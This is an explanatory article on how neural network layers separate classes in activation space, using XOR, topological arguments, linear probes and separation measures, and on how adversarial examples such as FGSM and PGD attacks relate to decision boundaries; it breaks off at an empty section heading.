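# Class clusters in activation space and what they explain about adversarial examples

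## What does it mean to treat a layer's activations as a space?

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which compute the label in stages called layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and any list of numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point, so a picture has a position at every layer. In a trained network, pictures of the same class usually get closer together from layer to layer, even when they don't form groups by their raw pixel values. Researchers use this geometry to explain how networks recognise things and why a change too small to see can make a network give the wrong label.

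### From pixels to points

CIFAR-10, a standard test set, holds 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers. The simplest classifier that Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026), in *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, teach in their Stanford course turns those numbers into ten class scores in one step:

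scores = Wx + b

Here x is the picture as a list of 3,072 numbers, W is a table of weights with one row per class, and b adds a constant to each score. The predicted class is the one with the highest score. A deep network puts hidden layers before this step. A typical hidden layer also computes Wx + b, with its own weights, and then sets every negative result to zero, which is called ReLU. Without a nonlinearity of some kind, the chain of layers would be equivalent to a single linear map. Image networks also use filters that slide across the picture and pooling steps that keep the largest value in each small neighbourhood, but they too usually end in a linear readout like the one above.

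For each input, every unit in a layer outputs one number. The list of these numbers is the layer's activation vector, and the activation space is the space of all such vectors, with one axis per unit. Input space is the equivalent for raw images, with one axis per pixel value.

Suppose the last hidden layer has only two units, so its activation space is a plane. Three cat photographs give the activation vectors (3, 1), (4, 1) and (5, 1), and three dog photographs give (1, 3), (1, 4) and (1, 5). The class mean, which is the average of a class's activation vectors, is (4, 1) for the cats and (1, 4) for the dogs. Vectors of the same class are at most 2 apart, while the class means are about 4.2 apart. Each class therefore forms a class cluster, meaning that its activation vectors are close together compared with their distance from the other class's vectors.

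If the readout uses the first unit as the cat score and the second as the dog score, the scores tie along the diagonal where the two units are equal. This line is the decision boundary, where the classifier switches from one class to the other. A point's margin is its distance to that boundary, which is about 1.4 for the cat at (3, 1) and 2.8 for the cat at (5, 1). With a third unit the boundary becomes a plane, and with hundreds it becomes a hyperplane, the equivalent of a plane in more dimensions.

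The network also has a decision boundary in input space, the set of pictures on which the two scores tie. The layers between the input and the last layer bend this boundary. A picture's margin can be small in pixels but large in the last layer, so a margin means little unless the space is specified.

### Three meanings of "separate"

When people say that a network "separates" the classes, they may mean any of three things. The weakest is that no point belongs to more than one class. In one of the cases that Li and colleagues draw as hard for a linear classifier, one class fills a ring around the origin and the other fills everything inside and outside the ring. These classes do not overlap, but no straight line divides them.

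Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, call a set of objects linearly separable when a hyperplane in the layer's space can sort them into the two desired groups. Linearly separable classes don't have to form compact clusters. For example, two long, thin, parallel strips with a narrow gap between them are linearly separable because a line fits in the gap. But they aren't compact clusters, since a point at one end of a strip is far nearer to the other class than to the far end of its own.

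With two classes, each stronger claim implies the weaker ones. If each class lies in its own ball and the balls do not touch, a flat surface fits between them, and classes on opposite sides of a flat surface cannot overlap. The converses do not hold. A linear readout with high test accuracy is good evidence that the classes are close to linearly separable at the last hidden layer, but it is not, on its own, evidence of clusters.

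### Why pixel distance is a poor guide

Looking for clusters in input space, where each picture is already a point, works badly because pixel distance is a poor measure of how similar pictures look to people. Li and colleagues show this with a photograph and three altered copies, one partly covered, one shifted by a single pixel and one tinted. All three copies are the same pixel distance from the original, but a person would say some look much more like it than others.

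A small shift can move an image a long way in pixel space. If a row of six pixels alternates between black (0) and white (1), shifting the pattern by one place flips every pixel, and the straight-line distance between the two rows is √6, or about 2.4. A plain grey row, with every pixel at 0.5, is only about 1.2 from the original. By this measure, the stripes are closer to plain grey than to their own shifted copy. Photographs are smoother than stripes, but fur and whiskers behave similarly. A photograph of a cat can be far from a shifted copy of itself, while photographs of a cat and a dog on the same sofa share most of their pixels and are close together.

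Pixel distance carries some information about class. The course notes *Image Classification* report that a classifier which copies the label of the nearest training picture labels 35.4% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, where guessing would get 10%. Trained networks get about 95%.

### Manifolds and untangling

Pictures of real things occupy a small, orderly part of input space. Nearly every random setting of 3,072 numbers looks like static. If a cat slowly turns its head, its picture moves through input space along a smooth curve, and if the light also changes, the possible pictures fill out a surface. In this field, "manifold" loosely means such a surface, possibly curved, with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. The manifold hypothesis is that many kinds of natural data lie on or near manifolds.

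Much of this vocabulary comes from the study of vision in the brain. In *Untangling invariant object recognition*, DiCarlo and Cox (2007) treated the firing rate of each neuron as one axis of a space. About a million nerve cells carry the signal out of the eye, so a single glimpse is one point in a space of about a million dimensions. All the images that one face can cast on the retina, as it turns, moves and changes in size, form a curved surface that they called the object manifold. They rendered two model faces at 120 by 120 pixels, with mild changes of pose, position, scale and lighting, and found that the two manifolds were intertwined but did not cross. They compared them to "two sheets of paper crumpled together", which no plane can separate. On their account, the retina already holds the information about whose face it is, but in a format that a simple readout cannot use, and the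 later stages of vision untangle the manifolds step by step until a hyperplane can separate them.

Their main evidence came from monkeys, in which they and colleagues had found that linear classifiers could read an object's category from about 200 neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, the last stage of the pathway, despite changes in the object's position and size. More powerful nonlinear classifiers did not do substantially better. The same methods failed on an equally large population from V1, the first cortical stage, but that population was simulated, which weakens the comparison. Their picture of flattened inferotemporal manifolds also came from model neurons with hand-chosen responses, and they admitted that nobody knew how to get such responses from real images. Later recordings in rats support the general idea. *Emergence of transformation-tolerant representations of visual objects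 in rat lateral extrastriate cortex* reports that object representations grow more linearly separable from V1 to a higher visual area.

DiCarlo and Cox argued that the brain flattens object manifolds and keeps them apart, rather than squeezing each one into a compact cluster. The same neurons can then also tell where the object is and which way it faces. In the textbook ideal, every neuron ignores pose and position, so each manifold shrinks to a point, which they considered wasteful. Training only on class labels puts much less pressure on a network to keep such details, and late in training its last hidden layer can map each class to nearly a single point, a state known as neural collapse.

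Cohen and colleagues applied the neuroscience vocabulary to artificial networks and used "manifold" more broadly. In their work, a manifold can be the set of distorted copies of one picture, as in neuroscience, or all the sampled pictures that share a class label. Whether the second kind forms a smooth surface is an open question, and calling it a manifold is not evidence that it does.

### Small changes that alter the answer

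An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that the network's answer changes but the true class does not. Szegedy and colleagues first described them in deep networks in 2013. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy made the network GoogLeNet label a panda as a gibbon. They changed each pixel value by 0.007, which on that network's scale is the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

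The perturbation budget ε defines "slightly" as the largest change that an attack may make, measured in a stated norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line length of the whole change. On CIFAR-10, a common ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, or about 3% of the range from dark to bright. Because small changes add up, an attack that changes all 3,072 values by this much has an ℓ2 length of about 1.7, while switching one value from fully off to fully on has a length of 1.

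Both norms measure distance in pixels, but the problem shown by the striped row matters less at this scale. A picture within 8/255 of a cat photograph at every pixel will nearly always still show the cat, even though two pictures of the same cat can be far apart in pixels. The budget does not cover other harmless changes, such as a small shift, and *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) names broader notions of perceptual similarity as future work.

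To find a damaging change, an attacker can use the same calculus that trains the network. Training lowers a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that is high when a network with weights θ gives picture x a low score for its true label y. The gradient ∇ₓL lists how fast the loss would rise with each pixel value. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues takes one step, moving every pixel value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

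x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

As Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out, the design aim was speed, and FGSM makes no attempt to find the smallest change that works. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is slower and stronger. It takes many steps of a smaller size α, computes a fresh gradient each time, and after each step pulls the picture back inside the budget (the operation Π):

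xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. Trying a better attack can only lower the figure. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist attacks and measured 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty steps, all with the same budget.

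Their training method was adversarial training, which means training on inputs perturbed to raise the loss as much as the budget allows. In symbols, it looks for the weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ within the budget of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In practice, one attacks each batch of pictures with PGD, using the network's current weights, and then updates the weights on the attacked pictures. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier mixed FGSM examples into training on handwritten digits, which cut the error rate on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on FGSM examples takes less computation, but Mądry and colleagues found that when large perturbations are allowed, it makes a network resistant to FGSM and leaves it vulnerable to PGD. Training against PGD worked better but lowered accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures to 87.3%, from 95.2% with ordinary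 training.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard that runs a fixed set of strong attacks on submitted networks, lists an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 0.0% robust accuracy at the 8/255 budget. The top entry in April 2026 reached 73.71% robust accuracy after training with 300 million extra synthetic images.

Mądry and colleagues sketch how both of the ordinary network's numbers can be true. They draw two classes of points separated by a straight line, then a small square around each point to represent the ℓ∞ budget. The line separates the points but cuts through some of the squares, so a network can separate the data well and still have adversarial examples. The sketch does not explain why the boundary should pass so close to practically every picture in the test set, or how such a small step in pixels becomes a large one by the last layer.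 In the two-unit example, the cat at (4, 1) has to move at least 2.1 units through activation space before the readout classifies it as a dog, while no pixel changes by more than 3% of its range, which is too little to see.

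## How can layers separate classes that are entangled in the input?

The readout at the end of a network can only divide its inputs with flat surfaces. If the classes are entangled in the pixels, the hidden layers have to move the points until a flat surface fits between the classes. In two or three dimensions we can follow every point by hand, and these small cases show most of the ways layers can separate classes.

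### Four points and two hidden units

XOR, short for "exclusive or", takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1, and returns 1 if they differ and 0 if they are equal. The four possible inputs are the corners of a square, and each class consists of two opposite corners. Ma (2025), in *Goodfellow Deep Learning*, a summary of a textbook chapter, presents XOR as a problem that no linear model can solve. If both corners of a class are on one side of a line, the midpoint between them is on that side too. Both classes have the same midpoint, the center of the square, so a line that separated them would need to have the center on both sides, which is impossible.

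A hidden layer of two ReLU units removes the problem:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

| Input (x₁, x₂) | XOR | Activation vector (h₁, h₂) | h₁ − 2h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (2, 1) | 0 |

The combination h₁ − 2h₂ equals the XOR value, so a linear readout with a threshold of 0.5 gets all four inputs right.

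Both units begin by adding x₁ and x₂, so the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) become indistinguishable, and the four inputs give only three sums, 0, 1 and 2. No single threshold can separate the middle sum from the other two. Without the ReLU, the units' outputs for these sums would be (0, −1), (1, 0) and (2, 1), which lie on a straight line. The ReLU changes the −1 to 0, which moves the first point off that line, so a straight line can now separate (1, 0) from the other two points.

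The two unequal inputs have merged into one point. The equal inputs have moved apart, from a distance of 1.4 to 2.2, and each is still closer to the other class than to the other equal input. So the classes are linearly separable, but only the unequal inputs form a cluster.

### A disc inside a ring

Olah's blog post *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* (2014) considers a harder case, in which one class fills a disc of radius 1/3 and the other fills a ring around it, from radius 2/3 to radius 1. Olah argues that no network can classify this data set unless some layer has at least three units, however many layers the network has.

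His proof treats each layer of width two separately. The layer computes tanh(Wx + b), where tanh is an S-shaped function that squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. If the matrix W is invertible, the layer is continuous and invertible (a homeomorphism). It can stretch and bend the plane, but it can't tear it or lay one part on another. The ring therefore still surrounds the disc after any number of such layers. No line can separate them, because if a closed loop lies entirely on one side of a line, so does everything inside it. If W is not invertible, it flattens the plane onto a line or a point, and some points of the disc land on points of the ring, where no later layer can separate them.

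The proof also covers the sigmoid, which has the same shape as tanh but runs from 0 to 1, and softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. It doesn't cover ReLU, which sends all negative numbers to zero and so has no inverse. When Olah trained a network with two hidden units on this problem, it got stuck at about 80% accuracy. If the data points were spread evenly, answering "ring" every time would do slightly better, at 83%, because the ring has five times the area of the disc.

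Adding a third coordinate, x² + y², makes the classes easy to separate. This coordinate is each point's squared distance from the centre, so it bends the flat sheet into a bowl, with the disc below a height of 1/9 and the ring above 4/9. A horizontal plane at a height of 1/4 separates them.

A ReLU layer can't compute squares exactly, but three units can approximate a point's distance from the centre. Each unit applies ReLU to the point's position along one of three directions in the plane, spaced 120 degrees apart. For a point at distance r from the centre, the three activations add up to between 0.87r and r, whatever the angle. The sum stays below 0.34 on the disc and above 0.57 on the ring, so a readout that compares it with 0.45 classifies every point correctly. The ring is still spread out around the disc's new position, and its opposite sides don't form a cluster any more than the equal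 inputs in XOR do.

### Why extra dimensions help

In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how much room extra dimensions give a linear classifier. Take p points in N dimensions in general position, meaning that no three lie on a line, no four on a plane, and so on. There are 2ᵖ ways to divide them into two labelled classes. Cover's theorem gives the number of these labellings that a hyperplane can separate:

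2 × [ C(p−1, 0) + C(p−1, 1) + … + C(p−1, N) ]

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For four points in the plane, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 separable labellings out of 16. For the corners of a square, the two inseparable labellings are XOR and XOR with the labels swapped. In three dimensions, the formula has one more term, which raises the count to 16, so every labelling is separable.

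The effect of adding dimensions grows with the number of points. With 20 points, a line in the plane can separate about 0.04% of the labellings. A hyperplane can separate 3% of them in five dimensions, half in nine, 99% in fourteen and all of them in nineteen. The university notes *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* give an approximation for large numbers of points, where the share rises abruptly. For 1,000 points, it rises from under 0.1% at 450 dimensions to over 99.9% at 550.

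A linear map into a larger space doesn't help separate the classes, because the points stay on a flat sheet inside it and are not in general position. The layer has to bend the sheet, as the ReLU did in the XOR example and the squared distance did for the ring.

It is less clear how far the theorem applies to real data. It treats every labelling as equally likely, and 37steps' *curse of dimensionality* objects that this does not hold in practice. Real labels follow patterns, so photographs of cats can be much easier to separate from photographs of dogs than a random half of the pictures from the other half. A layer wide enough to make random labels separable would also fit the training pictures whether or not the labels meant anything, so this fit is no evidence that the layer can separate new pictures. CIFAR-10 has about 20 pictures per pixel dimension, far too many for a flat surface in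 pixel space to fit random labels.

### Stretching and folding

Some entangled classes can be separated without an extra dimension. For example, two spirals that wind around each other don't enclose each other, so a layer of width two can in principle unwind them by stretching. Olah trained a tanh network with four hidden layers that turned two slightly entangled spirals into linearly separable curves. Another network failed to separate spirals that were more entangled.

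When a network can't fully separate entangled classes, Olah expected it to pull them apart and stretch the part where they are caught as thin as possible, so that few data points lie in it. Accuracy would be high, but in the stretched region a small change in the input would make a large change in the output. Olah connected this sensitivity with the adversarial examples that Szegedy and colleagues had just reported, but he did not test this conjecture.

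Folding lays one part of a space on top of another, which no invertible layer can do. Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020), in *Topology of Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate folding with two concentric circles. Replacing each point (x, y) by (|x|, |y|) folds the plane twice and puts all four quarters of each circle in the same place. After these folds, x + y is below 0.48 on Olah's disc and above 0.66 on his ring, so a line separates them without a third dimension. If the ring's inner radius were less than about 1.4 times the disc's radius, no line would separate them after these two folds.

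A single ReLU doesn't fold in this sense. It flattens the negative half of an axis to zero, where a fold would lay it over the positive half. But two ReLU units and an addition make a fold, since

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The XOR network contains one as well. As the sum x₁ + x₂ goes from 0 to 2, the readout's score, h₁ − 2h₂, rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. The inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), the class that was scattered in the hidden layer, therefore get the same score.

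### Counting pieces and holes

Naitzat and colleagues studied whether trained networks simplify the shape of each class, as these examples suggest. They described shape with Betti numbers, which count features that stretching doesn't change. β₀ counts separate pieces, β₁ counts holes like the one in a ring, and β₂ counts enclosed hollows. A solid ring has one piece and one hole, so its Betti numbers are (1, 1, 0). A hollow ball has one piece and one hollow, so its Betti numbers are (1, 0, 1).

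They built three data sets of known shape, each with a green and a red class. In the first, nine green discs fill nine holes in a red disc. The second has nine pairs of linked solid rings, one green and one red in each pair. The third has nine nests, each with a red ball inside a green shell inside a larger red shell. For most architectures, they trained at least 30 networks, which made no mistakes on the training points and misclassified about 0.01% of new ones.

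Counting the pieces and holes in a finite sample of points requires deciding which points are neighbours. Naitzat and colleagues connected each point to its nearest neighbours and measured the distance between two points as the number of connections between them. They chose settings that gave the right counts for the input and used them at every layer. In nearly all the networks, each class ended as a single piece without holes or hollows. The counts fell fastest in ReLU networks. In tanh networks, they fell more slowly and occasionally rose. The linked rings were the hardest to simplify, and some of their holes persisted through many layers. In networks with fewer layers, most of the simplification happened in the last ones.

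They then tried MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. They reduced each image to 50 numbers and used networks that told zeros from all other digits. The table gives the sum of the three Betti numbers for the zeros at the finest of three scales.

| Activation | Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | 525 | 408 | 356 | 266 | 233 | 145 | 156 | 88 | 30 | 20 | 9 |
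| Leaky ReLU | 525 | 340 | 182 | 108 | 38 | 16 | 10 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU | 525 | 199 | 106 | 27 | 13 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The result depends heavily on the scale. At a middle scale the zeros had a total of only 6 at the input, and at the coarsest scale they were a single piece from the start, so there was nothing to simplify. With the artificial data, the researchers could choose the scale that gave the known answer, but they couldn't do this for the handwritten zeros because nobody knows the true shape of that set.

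Naitzat and colleagues attribute the difference between activation functions to invertibility. ReLU can collapse a complicated region to a point, while tanh is invertible and preserves every Betti number in exact arithmetic. In their view, tanh networks simplify shapes only because computers round the tanh of a large number to exactly 1. But leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by 0.2 instead of setting them to zero, is also invertible, and it doesn't level off at large values. With leaky ReLU, the total Betti number on MNIST still fell from 340 to 1 across layers of equal width, which are one-to-one unless a weight matrix is singular.

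A more likely explanation is that part of the fall is geometric. When a layer squeezes two pieces of a class close together, the nearest-neighbour method connects them and counts them as one, even if they are still separate. That would weaken the claim about topology but not the evidence that classes contract, which is what matters for class clusters.

Simplifying each class is also different from separating the classes. Betti numbers describe each class on its own. When the third coordinate lifts the ring above the disc, a plane separates the two classes, but the ring still has its hole.

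### Linked rings

*Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* (Ren and Lim, 2026) measures entanglement between classes directly. Its main example is two classes shaped like rings and joined like links of a chain. The linking number counts how many times one closed curve winds through another. One can compute it by drawing the rings on paper, giving each a direction, marking each crossing between them as +1 or −1 depending on the directions, and halving the total. The two linked rings have a linking number of 1 or −1.

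Rings on opposite sides of a plane have a linking number of 0, since each can shrink to a point without crossing the plane. A network that classifies the rings with a linear readout therefore has to bring their linking number to 0 before the readout. The number is always an integer, so it can't change gradually from 1 to 0 as the rings move smoothly. It can change only when one ring passes through the other.

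Ren and Lim prove that a plain ReLU network with three units per layer can't separate linked rings of different classes at any depth. An invertible linear map can flip the sign of the linking number but can't make it zero. A map that isn't invertible flattens space onto a plane or something smaller, where the images of linked rings must cross. Points of different classes then merge, and no later layer can separate them. The ReLU can't unlink the rings either. If each point slides in a straight line from its position before the ReLU to its position after, two points can meet only at the end of the slide, because ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers. The rings therefore never pass through each other on the way, and if they meet at the end, points of different classes have again merged.

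The same argument works for any continuous monotonic activation function, including tanh and leaky ReLU, and for linked shapes in higher dimensions. In the plane, a point inside a closed curve counts as linked with it, so the theorem also covers the disc in the ring and extends Olah's result to ReLU.

A fold gets around the theorem. Suppose that ring A lies flat around the origin and ring B stands upright, with its centre on A's edge:

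A = (cos t, sin t, 0)

B = (0, 1 + cos s, sin s)

A passes through the opening of B once. Replacing y with |y| doesn't change B, because its y is never negative, but it folds one half of A onto the other. A then passes through B's opening twice, in opposite directions, and the two passes cancel. Replacing y with 1 − y and then taking the absolute value of all three coordinates makes y + z − x at most 0 on A and at least 1 on B, so a plane separates them.

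Several common architectures can fold without extra width. Residual networks, or ResNets, have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and this is enough to make an absolute value from one ReLU per coordinate:

|x| = x + 2 · ReLU(−x)

GELU and Swish, two smooth relatives of ReLU, dip below zero before they rise, so they can fold space directly. Attention, the transformer operation that mixes information between positions in a sequence, can produce a V-shaped curve that acts like an absolute value near zero. Models built only from invertible steps can't unlink the rings.

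To test the theorem, Ren and Lim thickened the rings into tubes and trained networks of width three on 6,000 points, with 30 random starts for each design. The best plain ReLU network reached 92.8%, while the best GELU networks and ResNets reached 100%. The average accuracy of the plain ReLU networks fell from 84.3% with three layers to 50.3% with twenty, which is no better than guessing. The theorem doesn't predict that fall, which Ren and Lim attribute to the difficulty of training deep, narrow networks.

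They also measured the smallest distance between the rings at each layer of one network of each kind. The distance was 0.83 at the input. In the plain ReLU network it shrank to zero by the second layer, so the network had merged parts of the two classes and made errors there. In the ReLU network with skip connections, the first layer unlinked the rings and the later layers moved them apart. The distance fell to 0.38, then grew to 3.73 by the last layer.

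More width also removes the obstacle. In principle, a width one greater than the number of input dimensions is enough, because a ReLU network that wide can approximate any continuous function of the input. But training doesn't necessarily find the solution. On linked spheres in seven dimensions, average accuracy was 87.9% for networks of width seven and 86.7% for width eight, and it passed 99% only at width 28.

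It is doubtful whether any of this limits real image classifiers. Ren and Lim looked for links between CIFAR-10 classes after projecting each image onto the three directions in which the data vary most. They found links between deer and dogs in 91% of runs, and between frogs and ships in 18%. Among networks no wider than the input and without skip connections, the best network with a GELU-like activation beat the best with any other activation by 1.2 percentage points on deer against dogs, but by only 0.1 points on frogs against ships. Ren and Lim call this suggestive and warn that the links may come from the reduction to three dimensions. Their control supports this warning, since random projections to three dimensions showed links in 31 to 43 of the 45 class pairs, compared with 21 for the original projection.

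Image networks usually have more dimensions than they need. A typical first layer of 64 filters turns the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 picture into 65,536, and most modern designs also have skip connections.

### Why training separates the classes

Training leads a network to separate entangled classes because the readout is linear. Training adjusts all the layers together to lower the loss, but the readout can only place flat boundaries in the last hidden layer's activation space. With two classes, it can label every training example correctly if and only if the two classes' activation vectors are linearly separable.

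The network converts its scores into probabilities, and the usual loss on one picture is −log p, where p is the probability it assigns to the true class. If another class scores as high or higher, p is at most 1/2 and the loss is at least log 2, or about 0.69. With n training pictures, a single mistake therefore keeps the average loss at or above 0.69/n. The average loss can fall below that only if the hidden layers have made the training classes linearly separable.

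The gradient shows how the pressure reaches the hidden layers. Write z for a picture's activation vector in the last hidden layer, and w_A and w_B for the readout weights of two classes, A and B. For a picture of class A, the loss falls fastest when z moves in the direction

(1 − p)(w_A − w_B)

The push on z has this same direction for every picture of class A and the opposite direction for every picture of class B. The factor 1 − p makes the push strong for pictures the network gets wrong and weak for those it already classifies correctly with confidence. Training uses the chain rule to convert the desired movement of z into weight changes in every earlier layer, so no layer needs its own training objective to separate the classes.

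This argument applies directly only to the last hidden layer. The loss would be just as low if the earlier layers left the classes entangled and the last one separated them, so researchers have to measure whether separation is gradual. Linear separability also doesn't require clusters, as the XOR example showed, but Olah found a hint that trained networks form them anyway. He took networks with a 1% error rate on MNIST, removed the linear readout, and labelled each test image by the training images closest to it in the last hidden layer. The error rate fell by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points, which suggests that the layer had gathered images of the same digit close together.

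## How is class separation measured, and how does it grow from layer to layer?

The choice of measure affects how gradual the separation looks. Classes can become linearly separable at one layer but form compact clusters only several layers later, and some measures detect only the first change.

### Why plots can mislead

The simplest check is to plot a layer's activation vectors as dots, coloured by class. A layer can have hundreds of dimensions, so the vectors must first be reduced to two. A popular method, t-SNE, is designed to keep near neighbours together, at the expense of accuracy over larger distances. Schilling, Metzner and colleagues warn in *How deep is deep enough?* (2019) that the result can depend heavily on the method's settings, and that such plots can't be used to compare layers with different numbers of units.

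Some distortion is unavoidable when activations are plotted in two dimensions. Ten class means can all be the same distance from one another in nine dimensions, but only three points can be on a flat page. t-SNE can also break an even cloud of points into clumps, and it tends to draw tight and loose groups at a similar size. A separate cluster of cat pictures in a t-SNE plot therefore doesn't prove that their activations are close together in the layer.

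Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions in which the points vary most and drops the rest. Dropping directions can shorten the distance between two points but never lengthen it, so a gap between two classes in a PCA plot also exists in the full activation space. Classes that overlap in the plot may still be separate in that space.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on the activation vectors of one layer while the network's weights stay fixed. Its accuracy on new pictures estimates how linearly separable the classes are at that layer. Alain and Bengio introduced the method in 2016 and found that accuracy rose steadily with depth.

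An accurate probe, like an accurate readout, doesn't show that clusters are compact. Accuracy also can't rise above 100%, so it can miss changes in later layers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination*, trained an eight-layer ReLU network on CIFAR-10 and probed each layer on the training pictures. The probes were nearly perfect after the first few layers, but the numerical rank (roughly the number of directions in which the activation vectors vary noticeably) kept falling in later layers, which were still rearranging points that a flat surface could already divide.

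Schilling and colleagues add that a probe is itself trained, so its accuracy doesn't depend on the network alone. They prefer to measure separation directly from the distances between activation vectors.

### Distances within and between classes

Their generalized discrimination value (GDV) starts by rescaling every unit's output to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/2. It then compares two averages:

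GDV = (mean distance within classes − mean distance between classes) / √(number of units)

The value is near 0 for shuffled labels and becomes more negative as separation improves. Two equally large classes, each shrunk to a single point, give −1, which Schilling and colleagues describe as the value for perfect separation. The lowest possible value rises with the number of classes, because the rescaling fixes the total spread of the points. For ten equally large classes, it is about −0.75.

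In networks of 15 fully connected layers trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), the GDV fell rapidly over about five layers. The fall began at a later layer for harder images.

| Images | Layers before the rapid fall | GDV after the rapid fall |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 | −0.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2 | −0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | −0.1 |

In the first five layers on CIFAR-10, separation stayed flat or got worse. Schilling and colleagues suggest that complex images need preparatory steps that temporarily merge classes before later layers can separate them. Networks with 3, 7, 11 and 15 layers all followed the same curve, so the shallower ones stopped earlier along it. These networks had no convolutional filters and are poorly suited to photographs. The CIFAR-10 classes still overlapped heavily at the fifteenth layer.

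Layers with random weights don't lower the GDV. Schilling and colleagues generated 10,000 artificial sets of clusters, with an average GDV of −0.115, and passed each through a random linear map. The GDV rose by 0.008 on average, a slight loss of separation, and by 0.011 when an S-shaped function followed the map. Training can lower the GDV even without labels. In a network they trained to model unlabeled handwritten digits, the GDV fell for about 30 layers before it rose again. Pictures of the same digit have enough in common for a network to group many of them without labels.

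The GDV averages over all pairs of classes, so it can hide a pair that remains thoroughly mixed. It is also close to zero for two long strips that lie side by side along a diagonal, even though a straight line can separate them.

### Separation fuzziness and the constant factor

He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, used a measure that compares the scatter within classes to the scatter of the class means. SSw is the average of (x − m)(x − m)ᵀ over all activation vectors x, where m is the mean of the vector's own class. SSb is the same average for the class means around the overall mean. Separation fuzziness is

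fuzziness = Tr(SSw · SSb⁺)

The symbol ⁺ stands for an inverse restricted to the directions in which the class means differ, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of the matrix. In one dimension, the formula reduces to a ratio of two variances. Lower values mean better separation.

Suppose class A has examples at 0 and 2 and class B has examples at 6 and 8. The class means are 1 and 7, and the overall mean is 4. Every example is 1 away from its class mean, so SSw = 1, and both class means are 3 away from the overall mean, so SSb = 9. The fuzziness is 1/9, or about 0.11. If a layer halves the width of each class without moving its mean, the examples move to 0.5, 1.5, 6.5 and 7.5. SSw falls to 0.25, and the fuzziness falls to 1/36, or about 0.03. Halving the widths divides the fuzziness by four because SSw is an average of squared distances.

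A linear layer can't do this in one dimension, since it scales the widths and the gap by the same amount. Three ReLU units can:

h(x) = 0.5 + ½ ReLU(x) + ¾ ReLU(x − 2) − ¾ ReLU(x − 6)

This function halves distances inside each class and stretches the gap between the classes from 4 to 5.

He and Su found that in trained networks each layer multiplies the fuzziness of the training data by roughly the same factor ρ:

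fuzziness after layer l ≈ ρˡ × fuzziness of the raw input

On a logarithmic scale, this is a straight line. For fully connected networks of 4, 8 and 20 layers trained on Fashion-MNIST by three different methods, the correlation between the logarithm of the fuzziness and the layer number was between −0.997 and −1.000. In one 20-layer network, ρ was 0.818, so fuzziness halved about every three and a half layers and ended at about 2% of its starting value. The width of the classes relative to the distance between their means shrank more slowly, by about 10% per layer.

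The pattern emerges during training. Before training, fuzziness can even grow from layer to layer. The early layers improve first, followed by the later ones. In the 20-layer network, the straight line was clear after 100 of the 600 passes through the training data, but fuzziness at the last hidden layer took over 400 passes to settle.

Calling this result a law overstates how general it is. The main experiments used only 1,000 training images, shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels, and for each network He and Su chose the learning rate that gave the best fit to the law. They report that the law is unclear or absent without batch normalization, a step that keeps each unit's outputs at a standard mean and spread. Convolutional networks followed it only when filter size, depth and other settings were carefully balanced. In residual networks, the law held from block to block (a block is a group of layers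 with a skip connection around it), though less clearly in the deeper ResNet18. The fit was rougher on test images, and the law did not appear in the language model BERT.

A correlation close to −1 is also weak evidence for the law, because almost any steady decline produces one. He and Su trained one 20-layer network normally on CIFAR-10 and another in two stages, first one half of the layers and then the other. They count the second network as breaking the law, yet its correlation was −0.971, compared with −0.997 for the first. Both networks classified every training image correctly, but on new images the first was right 23.85% of the time and the second 19.67%. He and Su stress this difference, though both accuracies are low.

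### What the theory of linear networks proves

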